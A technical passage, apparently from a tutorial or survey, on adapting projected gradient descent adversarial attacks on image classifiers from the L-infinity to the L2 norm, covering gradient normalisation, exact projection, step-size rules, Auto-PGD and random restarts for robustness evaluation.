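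AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks* demonstrates the effect with a single step. Its attack mostly fails when it uses the raw gradient. Normalising each image's gradient gives a much higher success rate and makes every perturbation exactly the chosen length.

### A dispute over CleverHans

Users of CleverHans, a widely used library of attacks, have disagreed about whether PGD should normalise the gradient. In the GitHub discussion *Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation?*, a user reported that they couldn't find a normalisation step, though they weren't sure whether it happened somewhere else in the code. They pointed out that a later package from Mądry's laboratory did normalise the gradient.

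Another participant defended leaving out the normalisation, arguing that an attack that normalises before the projection no longer projects the true gradient step, so it isn't strictly projected gradient descent. The same participant granted that, in L2, changing the step size for each example would undo the effect of normalising.

The strict reading has some basis in optimisation theory. Textbook steepest ascent multiplies the unit step by the dual norm of the gradient, which in L2 gives the raw gradient, since ‖g‖₂ × g/‖g‖₂ = g. But in L-infinity the same rule gives ‖g‖₁·sign(g), which *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* prefers for smooth problems without noise. The standard L-infinity attack omits the dual-norm factor and takes steps of fixed size, so a faithful L2 conversion omits it too. The point about step sizes is correct but helps little in practice, because evaluators normally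 set one step size for all images.

The original complaint was probably mistaken about which version was under discussion. CleverHans' *attacks module*, the library's later documentation, describes a PGD attack built on its one-step gradient method and a function, `optimize_linear`, that finds the best step for a linear loss under a chosen norm. For L2, that step is the normalised gradient. IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils* includes a copy of the function, which returns the gradient's sign for L-infinity and the largest coordinate for L1, allowing for ties.

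An earlier version of CleverHans had a different and more serious fault. Its attack named after Mądry and colleagues accepted a setting for the L2 norm, but the step was always `eps_iter` times the sign of the gradient, and the setting affected only the clipping afterwards. Anybody who chose L2 got a sign attack inside an L2 ball, with no warning. The momentum attack in the same file, which averages gradients over several steps, did divide by the L2 norm for each image. The two attacks, given the same setting, could therefore produce quite different robust accuracies for the same classifier.

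### Zero and nearly zero gradients

Dividing a zero gradient by its length gives an undefined number that can spoil the rest of the run. Torchattacks avoids this by adding 10⁻¹⁰ to the length before dividing. A zero gradient then produces no step, a gradient of length 10⁻¹⁰ produces half of a full step, and one of length 10⁻¹² produces about 1% of a full step.

The CleverHans momentum attack handles the last case differently. It first divides the gradient by the larger of its mean absolute value and 10⁻¹², then divides the result by its L2 norm. On the attack's first iteration, an MNIST gradient with L2 norm 10⁻¹² still produces a full-length step.

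Neither treatment is clearly better. Shortening the step can leave an attack stuck on an image where the classifier is extremely confident, even though the gradient's direction is still useful. A full step avoids that, but when the gradient is so small that rounding errors dominate it, the attack moves in a more or less random direction. When the gradient is exactly zero, neither attack moves. An evaluator who counts the images with zero or tiny gradients can at least tell this kind of failure from one in which the attack moved properly and found nothing.

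### In L1, the steepest step is too narrow

The L2 step is both steepest and practical, but the steepest step in L1 is impractical because it changes only one value. An attack that takes 20 such steps on a CIFAR-10 image can alter at most 20 of the 3,072 values, which is why Tramèr and Boneh call it inefficient.

Their alternative, Sparse L1 Descent or SLIDE, updates a chosen share of the coordinates at once. At each step it does the following:

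1. It ranks the gradient entries by magnitude and keeps those at or above a chosen percentile.
2. It replaces the kept entries with their signs and sets the others to zero.
3. It divides the result by its L1 norm, multiplies by the step size and adds it to the perturbation.
4. It projects the perturbation back onto the L1 ball.

SLIDE also ignores entries that would push a pixel already at 0 or 1 out of range. The default percentile in the later CleverHans documentation is 99, which keeps about 8 of the 784 values on MNIST and 31 of the 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

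A SLIDE step gives a smaller first-order increase in the loss than the steepest step, because the increase is proportional to the average of the kept gradient magnitudes instead of the maximum. If the entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient follow a normal distribution, a SLIDE step achieves about three quarters of the steepest step's increase while changing 31 times as many values. Tramèr and Boneh found that SLIDE outperformed the single-coordinate attack and matched an L1 method that needs much more computation.

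A fixed share is still crude, because the best number of values to change depends on the image and its gradient. Croce and Hein showed that limiting pixels to between 0 and 1 is enough to make the true steepest L1 step less sparse, since once a pixel reaches either limit, the rest of the budget has to go to other pixels. Their attack starts by updating a fifth of all values, to explore widely. It then repeatedly resets that number to two thirds of the count of values changed in the best perturbation so far, so that later steps refine a few pixels.

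In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026), Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat tested how much L1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values. They fixed the L1 budget at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet, and capped the change to any one value. They then ran SLIDE, Croce and Hein's attack and a minimum-norm attack on ordinary networks, in 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset.

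In every combination, some cap of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the attack's original success, and the median was 97%. The largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. The effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², nearly tripled. It equals the number of changed values when all the changes are the same size, and it is d times the square of the efficiency ratio, computed on the perturbation instead of the gradient. So the successful perturbations that L1 attacks usually return are far more concentrated than they need to be, at least on ordinary networks.

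The attacks had to apply the cap during the search. Clipping a finished perturbation to the cap instead lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points, because it removed part of the perturbation without letting the attack make up for it with changes elsewhere. Shrinking a finished L-infinity perturbation to fit an L2 ball has the same weakness.

In two of the 18 combinations, the cap made the attack more successful. The success rate of Croce and Hein's attack on an ImageNet vision transformer rose from 63.5% to 67.25% when no value could change by more than 4/255. A cap only removes perturbations from the allowed set, so the uncapped attack could have found every adversarial example that the capped attack found. It missed some of them, probably because its steps led it towards perturbations that were too concentrated. The caps had less uniform effects on adversarially trained networks,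 and no single cap suited every attack and network.

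## Returning to the allowed set: the L2 ball and the pixel range

After a step along the normalised gradient, the image may be too far from the original, or some of its pixels may be below 0 or above 1. Lines 5 and 6 of the L-infinity loop fix these problems by clipping. In L2, line 5 has to shrink the whole perturbation instead, and applying line 6 afterwards no longer always gives the nearest allowed image.

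### A box, and a ball cut by a box

Projection replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it, measured by ordinary L2 distance even when the attack uses another norm. Under an L-infinity limit, each pixel i must stay within ε of its original value xᵢ and between 0 and 1. These two ranges overlap in a single interval for each pixel, so the allowed set is a box. The squared distance to the box is a sum with one term per pixel, and clipping each pixel to its interval makes every term as small as possible, so clipping gives the exact projection. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) proves that clipping to the two ranges can be done in either order.

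Under an L2 limit, the allowed set is a ball with pieces cut off wherever it sticks out of the pixel range. The usual recipe handles the ball first and the range second:

```
5  z = x + (z - x) * min(1, eps / (norm2(z - x) + 1e-10))
6  z = clip(z, 0, 1)
```

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) is one of many papers that describe PGD as projection onto the ball plus clipping to the pixel range. The result is always in the allowed set, because clipping only moves pixels back towards their original values, which can't lengthen the perturbation. But it may not be the nearest allowed point.

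Take an image with two pixels, x = (0.9, 0.5), and a radius of 0.5. Suppose a step moves it to u = (1.5, 0.9). The perturbation is (0.6, 0.4), with length 0.721, so line 5 shrinks it to (0.416, 0.277). The first pixel is now 1.316, and line 6 clips it to 1. The perturbation is then (0.1, 0.277), with length 0.295, which leaves 41% of the radius unused.

The nearest legal image to u is (1, 0.9), whose perturbation (0.1, 0.4) has length 0.412. The second pixel could therefore have kept its full change of 0.4. Line 5 shrank that change because the first pixel's change was large, but line 6 then removed most of the first pixel's change.

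### Finding the nearest legal point

Write w = u − x for the perturbation after the step. The exact projection solves

minimise Σ(δᵢ − wᵢ)² subject to Σδᵢ² ≤ ε² and −xᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ 1 − xᵢ

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, derive the solution by charging a price λ ≥ 0 for squared length. Each pixel's part of the problem is then

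(δᵢ − wᵢ)² + λδᵢ² = (1 + λ)·(δᵢ − wᵢ/(1 + λ))² + a constant

The best δᵢ is wᵢ/(1 + λ), or the nearest end of the pixel's interval if that value lies outside it. Adding x back gives

projection of u = clip(x + (u − x)/(1 + λ), 0, 1)

If clipping u is enough to bring it within the radius, λ is 0. Otherwise λ is the value that makes the perturbation's length exactly ε. That length never grows as λ rises, so bisection can find the right value. At λ = 0 the perturbation is too long. At λ = ‖w‖₂/ε − 1 it fits, because w/(1 + λ) has length ε even before clipping. The replacement for lines 5 and 6 is:

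```
w = z - x
d = clip(w, -x, 1 - x)
if norm2(d) > eps:
    lo, hi = 0, norm2(w) / eps - 1
    repeat 30 times:
        lam = (lo + hi) / 2
        d = clip(w / (1 + lam), -x, 1 - x)
        if norm2(d) > eps: lo = lam
        else: hi = lam
    d = clip(w / (1 + hi), -x, 1 - x)
z = x + d
```

Thirty halvings narrow the interval by a factor of about a billion. Each halving takes one pass over the pixel values and doesn't run the network, so the search adds very little computation compared with computing a gradient. Every image in a batch needs its own λ.

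When the perturbation is too long, the usual recipe is equivalent to the same formula with λ fixed at the upper end of the starting interval. In the two-pixel example, this makes λ 0.44, but the correct value is 0. The exact λ is never larger than this upper end, so the exact projection moves every pixel at least as far as the usual recipe does.

### Clipping first

An attack can also clip first and shrink second. The result is also in the allowed set, because shrinking a perturbation can't take the image out of the pixel range. In the two-pixel example, this order gives the exact answer, since the clipped perturbation already fits within the radius.

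It isn't exact in general, although the perturbation always has the same length as the exact one. If the clipped perturbation fits, both methods return it, and if it doesn't, both return one of length ε. They can differ in how they divide that length among the pixels. With the same x and u but a radius of 0.3, the three methods give:

| Method | Perturbation | Length | Distance from u |
|---|---|---|---|
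| Shrink, then clip | (0.100, 0.166) | 0.194 | 0.552 |
| Clip, then shrink | (0.073, 0.291) | 0.300 | 0.538 |
| Exact projection | (0.100, 0.283) | 0.300 | 0.514 |

Clipping first pulls the first pixel away from its limit of 1, where it could have stayed.

Liang and colleagues report that clipping first is "a much better approximation" in practice, but give no figures. They say that Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, uses this order. Auto-PGD is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein used to re-test published classifiers. However, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, describe Auto-PGD as relying on clipping afterwards. Because these descriptions differ, anyone for whom the order matters would need to check the code they are running.

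### What the approximations cost over a whole attack

PGD takes many steps, so a later step can recover some of the length that an earlier one lost. To see how much, suppose the loss in the two-pixel example is linear, with a gradient pointing along (0.6, 0.4), and the radius is 0.5. The best legal perturbation is (0.1, 0.490). Repeating the loop until the perturbation stops changing achieves these shares of the largest possible increase in the loss:

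| Step length | Shrink, then clip | Clip, then shrink | Exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 97.3% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% |

A small step pushes the first pixel only slightly past its limit, so shrinking the perturbation in the usual recipe takes little away from the second pixel. The usual recipe weakens the attack most when steps are long compared with the radius, or when the attack takes too few steps to recover. In this example, clipping first comes close to the best result at every step length, partly because the second pixel also has a limit and can't rise by more than 0.5.

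### Evidence from L1 attacks

The best evidence that the projection matters comes from the L1 norm. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein examined two earlier L1 versions of PGD, including SLIDE, which projected onto the L1 ball and then clipped. They proved that the resulting perturbation is never longer in L1 than the exact projection. It is strictly shorter whenever three conditions hold:

- u lies outside the L1 ball;
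- projecting u onto the ball leaves some pixel out of range;
- the exact projection uses the whole radius, or some pixel of u is within range and differs from its original value.

These conditions are easy to meet, so the approximation keeps pulling the attack towards the middle of the allowed set. Croce and Hein describe this as hiding part of the set from the attack.

In a simulation on random images with an L1 radius of 12, the exact projection kept perturbations on the surface of the ball. The approximation left them well inside it, especially after steps that changed fewer than 50 values, as SLIDE's steps do on CIFAR-10.

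They also tested each projection in SLIDE, the other earlier attack and two versions of their own attack, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, two robust networks and 100 iterations. The exact projection gave a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in almost every case. The improvement was slight for the two older attacks and larger for Croce and Hein's own. With the same number of iterations, their final attack beats SLIDE by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points on eleven of twelve networks. But it also adapts its step size and the number of values it changes, so only part of that lead can be due to the projection.

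There seems to be no comparable published measurement for L2. Croce and Hein expected the pixel range to matter most for L1, because the usual CIFAR-10 radius is 12 there, against 0.5 for L2. Radii in different norms aren't directly comparable, but the changes they allow to a single value support this expectation. An L1 budget of 12 would let one value change by 12, but the pixel range limits that change to at most 1. An L2 budget of 0.5 can't change any value by more than 0.5, and spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image it changes each by only 2.3/255. Most values in an ordinary photograph can change by that much without leaving the pixel range.

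### Images with many pixels at 0 or 1

A completely black pixel cannot get darker, and a completely white one cannot get lighter, however small the radius. MNIST digits have mostly black backgrounds, and product photographs often have pure white ones. With such images, the usual L2 method is most likely to waste its perturbation budget.

Suppose 80% of an MNIST image's pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient's entries have equal magnitudes and random signs. About half of those pixels, or 40% of the image, then have a gradient that points out of range. With a radius of 2, a single step of length 2 from the original image leaves a perturbation of length 2 × √0.6, or about 1.55, after clipping. The exact projection gives the same result, because the step is already within the L2 ball. With a longer step, the exact projection would leave a larger perturbation than scaling to the radius and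 then clipping, because it doesn't shrink the other pixels' changes to make room for changes that clipping removes.

Repeated steps help here as well. With steps of 0.2, the usual recipe eventually reaches more than 99% of the radius in this example. Falling short of the radius is mainly a concern for attacks that take only one or a few steps.

### Steps that leave out blocked pixels

In the MNIST example, most of the waste comes from the step itself, because the step spends 40% of its squared length on pixels that can't move. The projection can't give that length back to the others. A simple remedy is to remove those entries from the gradient before normalising it:

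```
set g to 0 wherever z = 0 and g < 0, or z = 1 and g > 0
```

The remaining pixels then get the full length of the step instead of 77% of it. SLIDE already does this in L1.

This simple version ignores only pixels exactly at a limit, and a pixel at 0.999 still gets its full share of the step. A more thorough method asks for the best perturbation in the whole allowed set if the loss were linear. For L2, the formula that Duhme and colleagues give comes to

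δᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · min(roomᵢ, t·|gᵢ|)

where roomᵢ is how far pixel i can move from its original value in the gradient's direction, and t is set so that the total length is ε. Pixels with too little room go all the way to their limit, and the others share what is left of the budget in proportion to their gradients. In the two-pixel example with a radius of 0.5, this gives (0.1, 0.490) at once. Finding t takes on the order of n log n operations for n pixel values.

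The formula comes from Auto-Frank-Wolfe, an attack by Boreiko and colleagues that works for every p-norm with p above 1. At each iteration, the attack moves part of the way from the current perturbation to the one given by the formula. Both are in the allowed set, which is convex, so every point between them is also in the set and the attack needs no projection. Duhme and colleagues used the attack to study how sparse and smooth perturbations are for p between 1 and 2, but their study doesn't show whether it finds more L2 adversarial examples than PGD.

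The pixel range changes the best step far more in L1 than in L2, because the best L1 step would change only a single value if there were no pixel range. Croce and Hein found that, at a radius of 12, the best allowed step changes an average of about 25 values in random images the size of CIFAR-10's.

### Whether projection works against the attacker

Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) object to projection itself in *Constrained Gradient Descent*. The gradient doesn't depend on the limits, so following it may keep pushing the image out of the allowed set while the adversarial examples inside the set lie in another direction. Each projection then undoes some of the progress towards a wrong answer.

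For a small L2 step, the exact projection can't undo all of it. Let z be the current legal image, αg a step along the gradient, and p the exact projection of z + αg. Because the allowed set is convex,

α·g·(p − z) ≥ ‖p − z‖₂²

so to first order the loss never falls. The approximate projections lack this guarantee. In the linear two-pixel example with a radius of 0.5, an attack that starts at the best perturbation, (0.1, 0.490), and takes a step of 0.1 ends up at (0.1, 0.474) under the usual recipe, with a lower loss. Under the exact projection it stays where it is.

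But a real network's loss is curved, and an attack can get stuck at a poor local maximum even if no single step lowers the loss. Lin and colleagues' Constrained Gradient Descent (CGD) therefore lets the image leave the allowed set for a while. It adds to the loss a penalty equal to the sum of the squared amounts by which pixels exceed their limits. If the image goes beyond a threshold, which tightens as the attack goes on, CGD halves the weight on misclassification. It then rounds and clips the image to get a legal one to test.

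In tests on networks trained to resist attacks, CGD found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD for targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label. On CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 16/255, it found on average 1.2% to 5.1% more than Auto-PGD with the best of three older losses. On ImageNet, it found 11.0% more at 4/255 and 13.6% more at 8/255.

Most of that came from a new loss, which penalises every label that scores above the target. When Auto-PGD used the same loss, CGD found only 0.3% to 1.3% more adversarial examples, and the difference was statistically significant in 11 of 16 comparisons. CGD also used a different step rule, and Lin and colleagues tuned its starting threshold for each defence, so dropping the projection may account for even less.

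Against one CIFAR-10 defence, with the same loss, CGD found an average of 199 examples per 10,000 attempts that Auto-PGD missed, and Auto-PGD found 165 that CGD missed. This supports running both attacks more than replacing one with the other. All these tests used the L-infinity norm, where clipping is already exact, and Lin and colleagues left other norms to future work.

Croce and Hein's L1 attack also searches outside the allowed set. It spends 30% of its iterations at three times the intended radius, 30% at twice the radius and the last 40% at the radius itself, projecting the image onto the smaller set between phases. This worked better than using the intended radius throughout. Other attacks avoid clipping to the pixel range by writing each pixel as a tanh function of an unrestricted variable.

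### Adding a cap on each pixel

An evaluator may want to limit both the total length of a perturbation and the change to any one pixel. With an L2 radius of 0.5 and a cap of 8/255, an attack on a CIFAR-10 image must change at least 254 of the 3,072 values to reach the full radius. Only the limits on δᵢ change in the exact projection. The lower limit becomes the larger of −xᵢ and −c, and the upper limit becomes the smaller of 1 − xᵢ and c, where c is the cap. The bisection proceeds as before. Wang and colleagues' derivation covers this case because it holds for any lower and upper limits on either side of zero.

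Experiments with such joint limits have mostly used other norms. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Croce and Hein gave an exact projection for the combination of a limit on the number of changed pixels, a cap, and the pixel range. Shirian and colleagues combined a cap with an L1 budget and found the exact projection by bisection.

In their tests, clipping the perturbation to the cap only at the end worked far worse than enforcing the cap throughout the search. With Croce and Hein's L1 attack and a cap of 16/255, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 46.7% with clipping at the end and 92.2% with projection at every step. The gap would probably be smaller with an L2 budget, which favors concentrated changes less than an L1 budget does, but there seems to be no published test of an L2 budget with such a cap.

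### Rounding to whole brightness steps

Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so saving a perturbed image requires rounding it. Lin and colleagues noticed that rounding could make a successful PGD image fail, so at every iteration they tested a rounded copy but continued the attack from the unrounded image.

Rounding pixel values to multiples of 1/255 can push a perturbation outside the L2 ball. This can't happen with an L-infinity limit if the original values and the radius are both multiples of 1/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, the rounding errors typically have a combined L2 norm of about 0.06, which can increase a perturbation's L2 norm from 0.500 to about 0.504. An evaluator who needs a valid image file should measure the perturbation again after rounding, or run the attack at a slightly smaller radius.

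## Setting the step size, the starting points and the loss

After the radius, step direction and projection are converted, the value of `alpha`, the random start and the loss are still those of the L-infinity loop. Leaving them unchanged can make the attack fail badly, even if its geometry is right.

### What copied step sizes do

Mądry and colleagues used 20 steps of 2/255 for their strongest L-infinity attack on CIFAR-10. If an L2 attack with a radius of 0.5 keeps those numbers, each normalised step has an L2 length of 2/255, so the 20 steps can move the image at most 0.157 from its starting point, or 31% of the radius. On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 can move the image at most 0.4, or 20% of a radius of 2.

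If the attack starts at the original image, it searches a much smaller ball than the evaluator intended. Suppose the distances to the nearest adversarial examples are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true robust accuracy at radius 0.5 is then 50%, but this attack would measure at least 84%, because its perturbations have a norm of at most 0.157. The evaluator can detect the problem by checking whether the loss is still rising at the last step and whether the final perturbation's norm is well below 0.5 instead of near it.

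A random start hides the second symptom, because a random point in the L2 ball almost always lies near the surface, so the perturbation has a norm of about 0.5 from the beginning and keeps it. But a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so the attack has to replace that noise with a perturbation along the gradient. If the gradient's direction stays fixed, small steps with a total length of s achieve about tanh(s/ε) of the largest possible increase in the loss. With s = 0.157 and ε = 0.5, that is 30%, and noise still makes up 91% of the perturbation's squared length.

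Steps can also be too long. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 is a step of L2 length 0.43, which is 87% of the radius. An L2 attack takes steps this long if it keeps the sign step, or if someone sets the normalised step to the same length. At the surface of the ball, a step of 0.43 at right angles to the perturbation turns it by about 41 degrees, so the attack can jump over a narrow region of adversarial examples.

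| Fault | Loss during the run | Final L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Steps too short, start at the original | Still rising at the end | Well below the radius |
| Steps too short, random start | Still rising at the end | Near the radius, but mostly noise |
| Steps too long | Jumps at once, then zigzags or stalls | Near the radius |
| Gradient close to zero | Flat from the beginning | Almost the same as at the start |

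These curves are best plotted for a few individual images, because averaging over a test set smooths out the zigzags. Clipping to the pixel range can also leave the norm somewhat below the radius, even when the attack is working properly.

When the loss zigzags, an attack may find an adversarial example and then step away from it. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries doesn't check for success during the run. The L2 version in Torchattacks also returns only the last image. Its defaults are a radius of 1, a step size of 0.2 and 10 steps, which allow a total movement of twice the radius. If someone changes only the radius, to the 3 customary on ImageNet, the steps can cover at most two thirds of the radius.

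### Three rules for a fixed step

For their own L2 tests, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, so that the attack could reach the surface of the ball from any starting point inside it and still move further. The longest straight line through the ball is 2ε, so a total of 2.5ε leaves 0.5ε to spare. The rule assumes that the steps point in roughly the same direction. If they do, it works well even from a random start on the surface. In high dimensions, such a start is usually almost perpendicular to the steps, but the final perturbation still has a component of about tanh(2.5)ε, or almost 99% of its length, in their direction.

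Another common choice is ε/4, whatever the number of steps. Doldo and colleagues use it for runs of up to 1,000 steps, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses it for runs of 20, both in the L-infinity norm. Eight such steps can cross the whole ball, so reaching the surface is rarely a problem. The assumption is that the attack never needs adjustments much finer than a quarter of the radius.

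A more pessimistic rule treats the attack as a random walk. If T steps of length α point in independent random directions, their squared lengths add up, and the image ends up about α√T from its start. Setting that distance equal to the radius gives α = ε/√T, and doubling this adds a margin for error. The rule allows for a winding path, but it is only a rough guide because real gradients are not independent from step to step.

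For a CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, the rules give these step lengths:

| Number of steps | 2.5ε/T | ε/4 | ε/√T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.158 |
| 20 | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.125 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.016 |

The rules give similar step sizes for short runs but increasingly different ones for longer runs. Under 2.5ε/T, adding steps makes each step smaller without increasing the total distance the attack can travel. If the path behaved like a random walk, 100 steps of that length would take the image only a quarter of the radius from its start, and 1,000 steps would take it only 8%. So a longer run under this rule isn't necessarily a more thorough search.

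### How Auto-PGD adjusts the step

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the evaluator chooses only the number of steps. It starts with long steps to explore the allowed set, then shortens them when progress stalls. In L2, each step follows the normalised gradient, and the attack works like this:

1. **First step.** The step length η starts at 2ε. Since no two points in the ball are farther apart than that, the first step always reaches the surface, unless the pixel range gets in the way.
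2. **Momentum.** From then on, the attack computes an ordinary projected step. It adds 75% of that step to 25% of the previous movement and projects the result again. The momentum carries over some of the earlier direction while the steps are long.
3. **Checkpoints.** At fixed points in the run, the attack decides whether to halve η. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each interval after that is three percentage points shorter than the last, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
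4. **Halving.** The attack halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if it kept η unchanged at the last checkpoint and has not improved on its best loss since then.
5. **Return to the best point.** Whenever it halves η, the attack goes back to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

Each halving condition can catch a failure that the other would miss. Suppose the loss rises slightly on three steps, drops back on the fourth, and repeats this pattern. Exactly 75% of the steps raise the loss, so the success rate alone wouldn't trigger a halving, but the best loss never improves, which does trigger one.

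With a radius of 0.5, η starts at 1. Even if the attack halves η at every checkpoint up to step 93, η is still 0.0078 for the last few steps. This is almost exactly 2/255, the step size that was too short when used for a whole attack.

Auto-PGD also adapts to the length of the run. When Croce and Hein allowed more steps, the loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because the exploratory phase lasted longer. With a fixed step size, the loss levelled off early at every size they tried except extremely small ones, which didn't give better results either.

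### What the adjustment gains in each norm

The main comparison covers 43 networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Croce and Hein ran PGD with and without momentum, using steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, and gave every version 100 steps and five restarts. Auto-PGD matched or beat the best of the six versions on 32 networks with cross-entropy, and on 37 and 35 with two other losses. With cross-entropy, the networks' average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD, against 54.84% under the fixed-step version that most often did best.

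The average hides large differences between networks, and the best step size for each can't be known in advance. On one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy under plain PGD was 17.0% with steps of ε/10 and 4.4% with steps of 2ε. On another, it was 6.0% with steps of ε/4 and 17.2% with steps of 2ε.

Auto-PGD did clearly worse than the best fixed step mainly on networks where a step of 2ε worked best. On one of these, with cross-entropy loss, robust accuracy was 69.4% under Auto-PGD and 62.5% under plain PGD with the longest step. Croce and Hein suspect gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't help an attacker find them. In that case, very long steps act as a kind of informed random search.

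For L2, the same comparison covers only six networks, five on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and one on ImageNet at radius 3. Auto-PGD matched or beat all six fixed-step versions on four networks with cross-entropy, five with the margin loss and four with the logit-ratio loss. But the best fixed-step version was always within 0.05 percentage points of Auto-PGD. Even a poor choice of fixed step worsened the result by at most 0.21 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 points on ImageNet, or four images out of 1,000.

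The shape of the L2 ball probably explains some of this tolerance. If the gradient direction is constant and the perturbation is already close to the best point on the surface, each step and projection divides the remaining sideways error by 1 + α/ε. This factor is 1.1 for steps of ε/10, 1.25 for ε/4 and 3 for 2ε, so after 100 steps all three attacks reach practically the same point. In L-infinity, a step of 2ε pushes every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed interval, so the attack can test little more than the corners of the cube.

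This argument fails if the highest loss lies inside the ball. A normalised step doesn't get shorter as the gradient shrinks, so an attack with a fixed step size overshoots the maximum and goes back and forth across it. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) makes a similar criticism of sign steps, which can fail to converge even on convex problems. It replaces the sign with a scaling based on past gradients.

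The case for adaptive steps in L-infinity is less settled than Croce and Hein's results suggest. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD with a fixed sign step often returns to exactly the same image and then repeats the same steps. Stopping as soon as an image recurs gives the same robust accuracy as a full run, and it cut the number of steps by about 90% on four of their five ImageNet networks. An L2 attack is less likely to return to exactly the same pixel values while it is still moving, because its steps vary continuously with the gradient.

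Doldo and colleagues also compared this attack, with up to 500 steps of ε/4, against Auto-PGD with 100 steps and five restarts. The fixed step gave a lower robust accuracy on five of seven CIFAR networks, in four cases by 7 to 11 points. Those large gaps look suspicious, because for one of the networks they report 69.35% with Auto-PGD, while Croce and Hein measured 61.47% with the same loss and nominally the same budget. The two papers' fixed-step results for that network are much closer, at 62.02% and 61.86%. Something probably went wrong in the newer Auto-PGD runs, so the comparison is good evidence that a fixed step can be competitive, but weaker evidence that it is stronger.

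Randomising the steps can also get an attack out of a loop. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) multiplied each pixel's sign step by its own random factor between 0 and 2. On an MNIST network in L-infinity, this lowered robust accuracy from 92.52% to 91.68% with 100 steps, while ordinary PGD reached 91.91% after 500. Applying the same random factors to a gradient with many sizeable entries would keep about 87% of a normalised L2 step's first-order gain, which seems a small loss for more varied steps.

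*SORA* (2026) derives a step length from a second-order model of the loss, with separate formulas for L-infinity and L2. It is a method for fast adversarial training, where each attack has to use very little compute, so its results don't show whether the formula would help in a thorough evaluation.

### Where to start, and how often

The L-infinity attack picks its random starting point by drawing each pixel's change separately. Doing the same in L2 gives a cube of starting points instead of a ball. To sample the ball uniformly, the attack draws a vector of normally distributed noise, scales it to length 1 and multiplies it by ε·u^(1/d), where u is a random number between 0 and 1 and d is the number of values in the image.

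The exponent 1/d puts nearly every sample near the ball's surface. The fraction of a ball's volume within r times its radius from the center is r^d. For MNIST, only 0.04% of the volume lies within 99% of the radius, and for CIFAR-10 the fraction is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. In practice, uniform sampling is the same as choosing a random direction and moving to the surface.

Torchattacks instead draws the length of the starting perturbation evenly between 0 and ε, so half of the starts lie within half the radius. A comment in the code nevertheless describes the start as uniformly random. Drawing the length this way may do no harm, and it gives a wider range of starting distances. There seems to be no published test of which method finds more L2 adversarial examples.

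Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) argue in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* that attacks should start far from the original image, where gradients are more reliable. Their L-infinity attack starts by shifting every pixel by either +ε or −ε. In L2, uniform sampling already produces starting noise of nearly the full length ε. But the attack must first remove that noise, so it makes sense to include the original image among the starting points.

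With a step of 2.5ε/T, the L2 loop now looks like this, where `project` is the exact projection onto the ball and the pixel range:

```
for each restart:
    if this is the first run: z = x
    else:
        n = normal noise with the shape of x
        z = clip(x + eps * n / norm2(n), 0, 1)
    repeat T times:
        g = gradient of the loss at z
        z = project(z + (2.5 * eps / T) * g / (norm2(g) + 1e-10))
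        if the classifier is wrong at z: return z
return "no adversarial example found"
```

Restarts help because different starting points can lead towards different wrong labels. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, going from one run to 20 lowered L-infinity robust accuracy by 2.8 points with 40 steps per run and by 2.5 points with 100. The gain is worthwhile, but it takes 20 times as much computation.

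A longer run is sometimes a better use of computation than more restarts. For a CIFAR-10 network, Chiang and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 47.04% with one run of 20 steps and 45.21% with ten such runs. A single run of 100 steps, half the total of the ten short runs, gave 45.29%. When Doldo and colleagues moved their attack to a new random start after each loop, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points on any of the seven networks.

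Simple probability implies that restarts have diminishing returns. If a run has a 30% chance of succeeding on a given image, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of finding an adversarial example. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, ten runs have only a 1% chance, and an even chance requires about 700 runs. The first few restarts therefore succeed on the easy images, and further ones can add nothing even when adversarial examples remain in places this attack hardly ever reaches.

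### When cross-entropy stops giving a direction

A good step rule is useless if the gradient is missing. Let z_i be the classifier's score for label i, p_i the probability it assigns to that label, and y the correct label. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is

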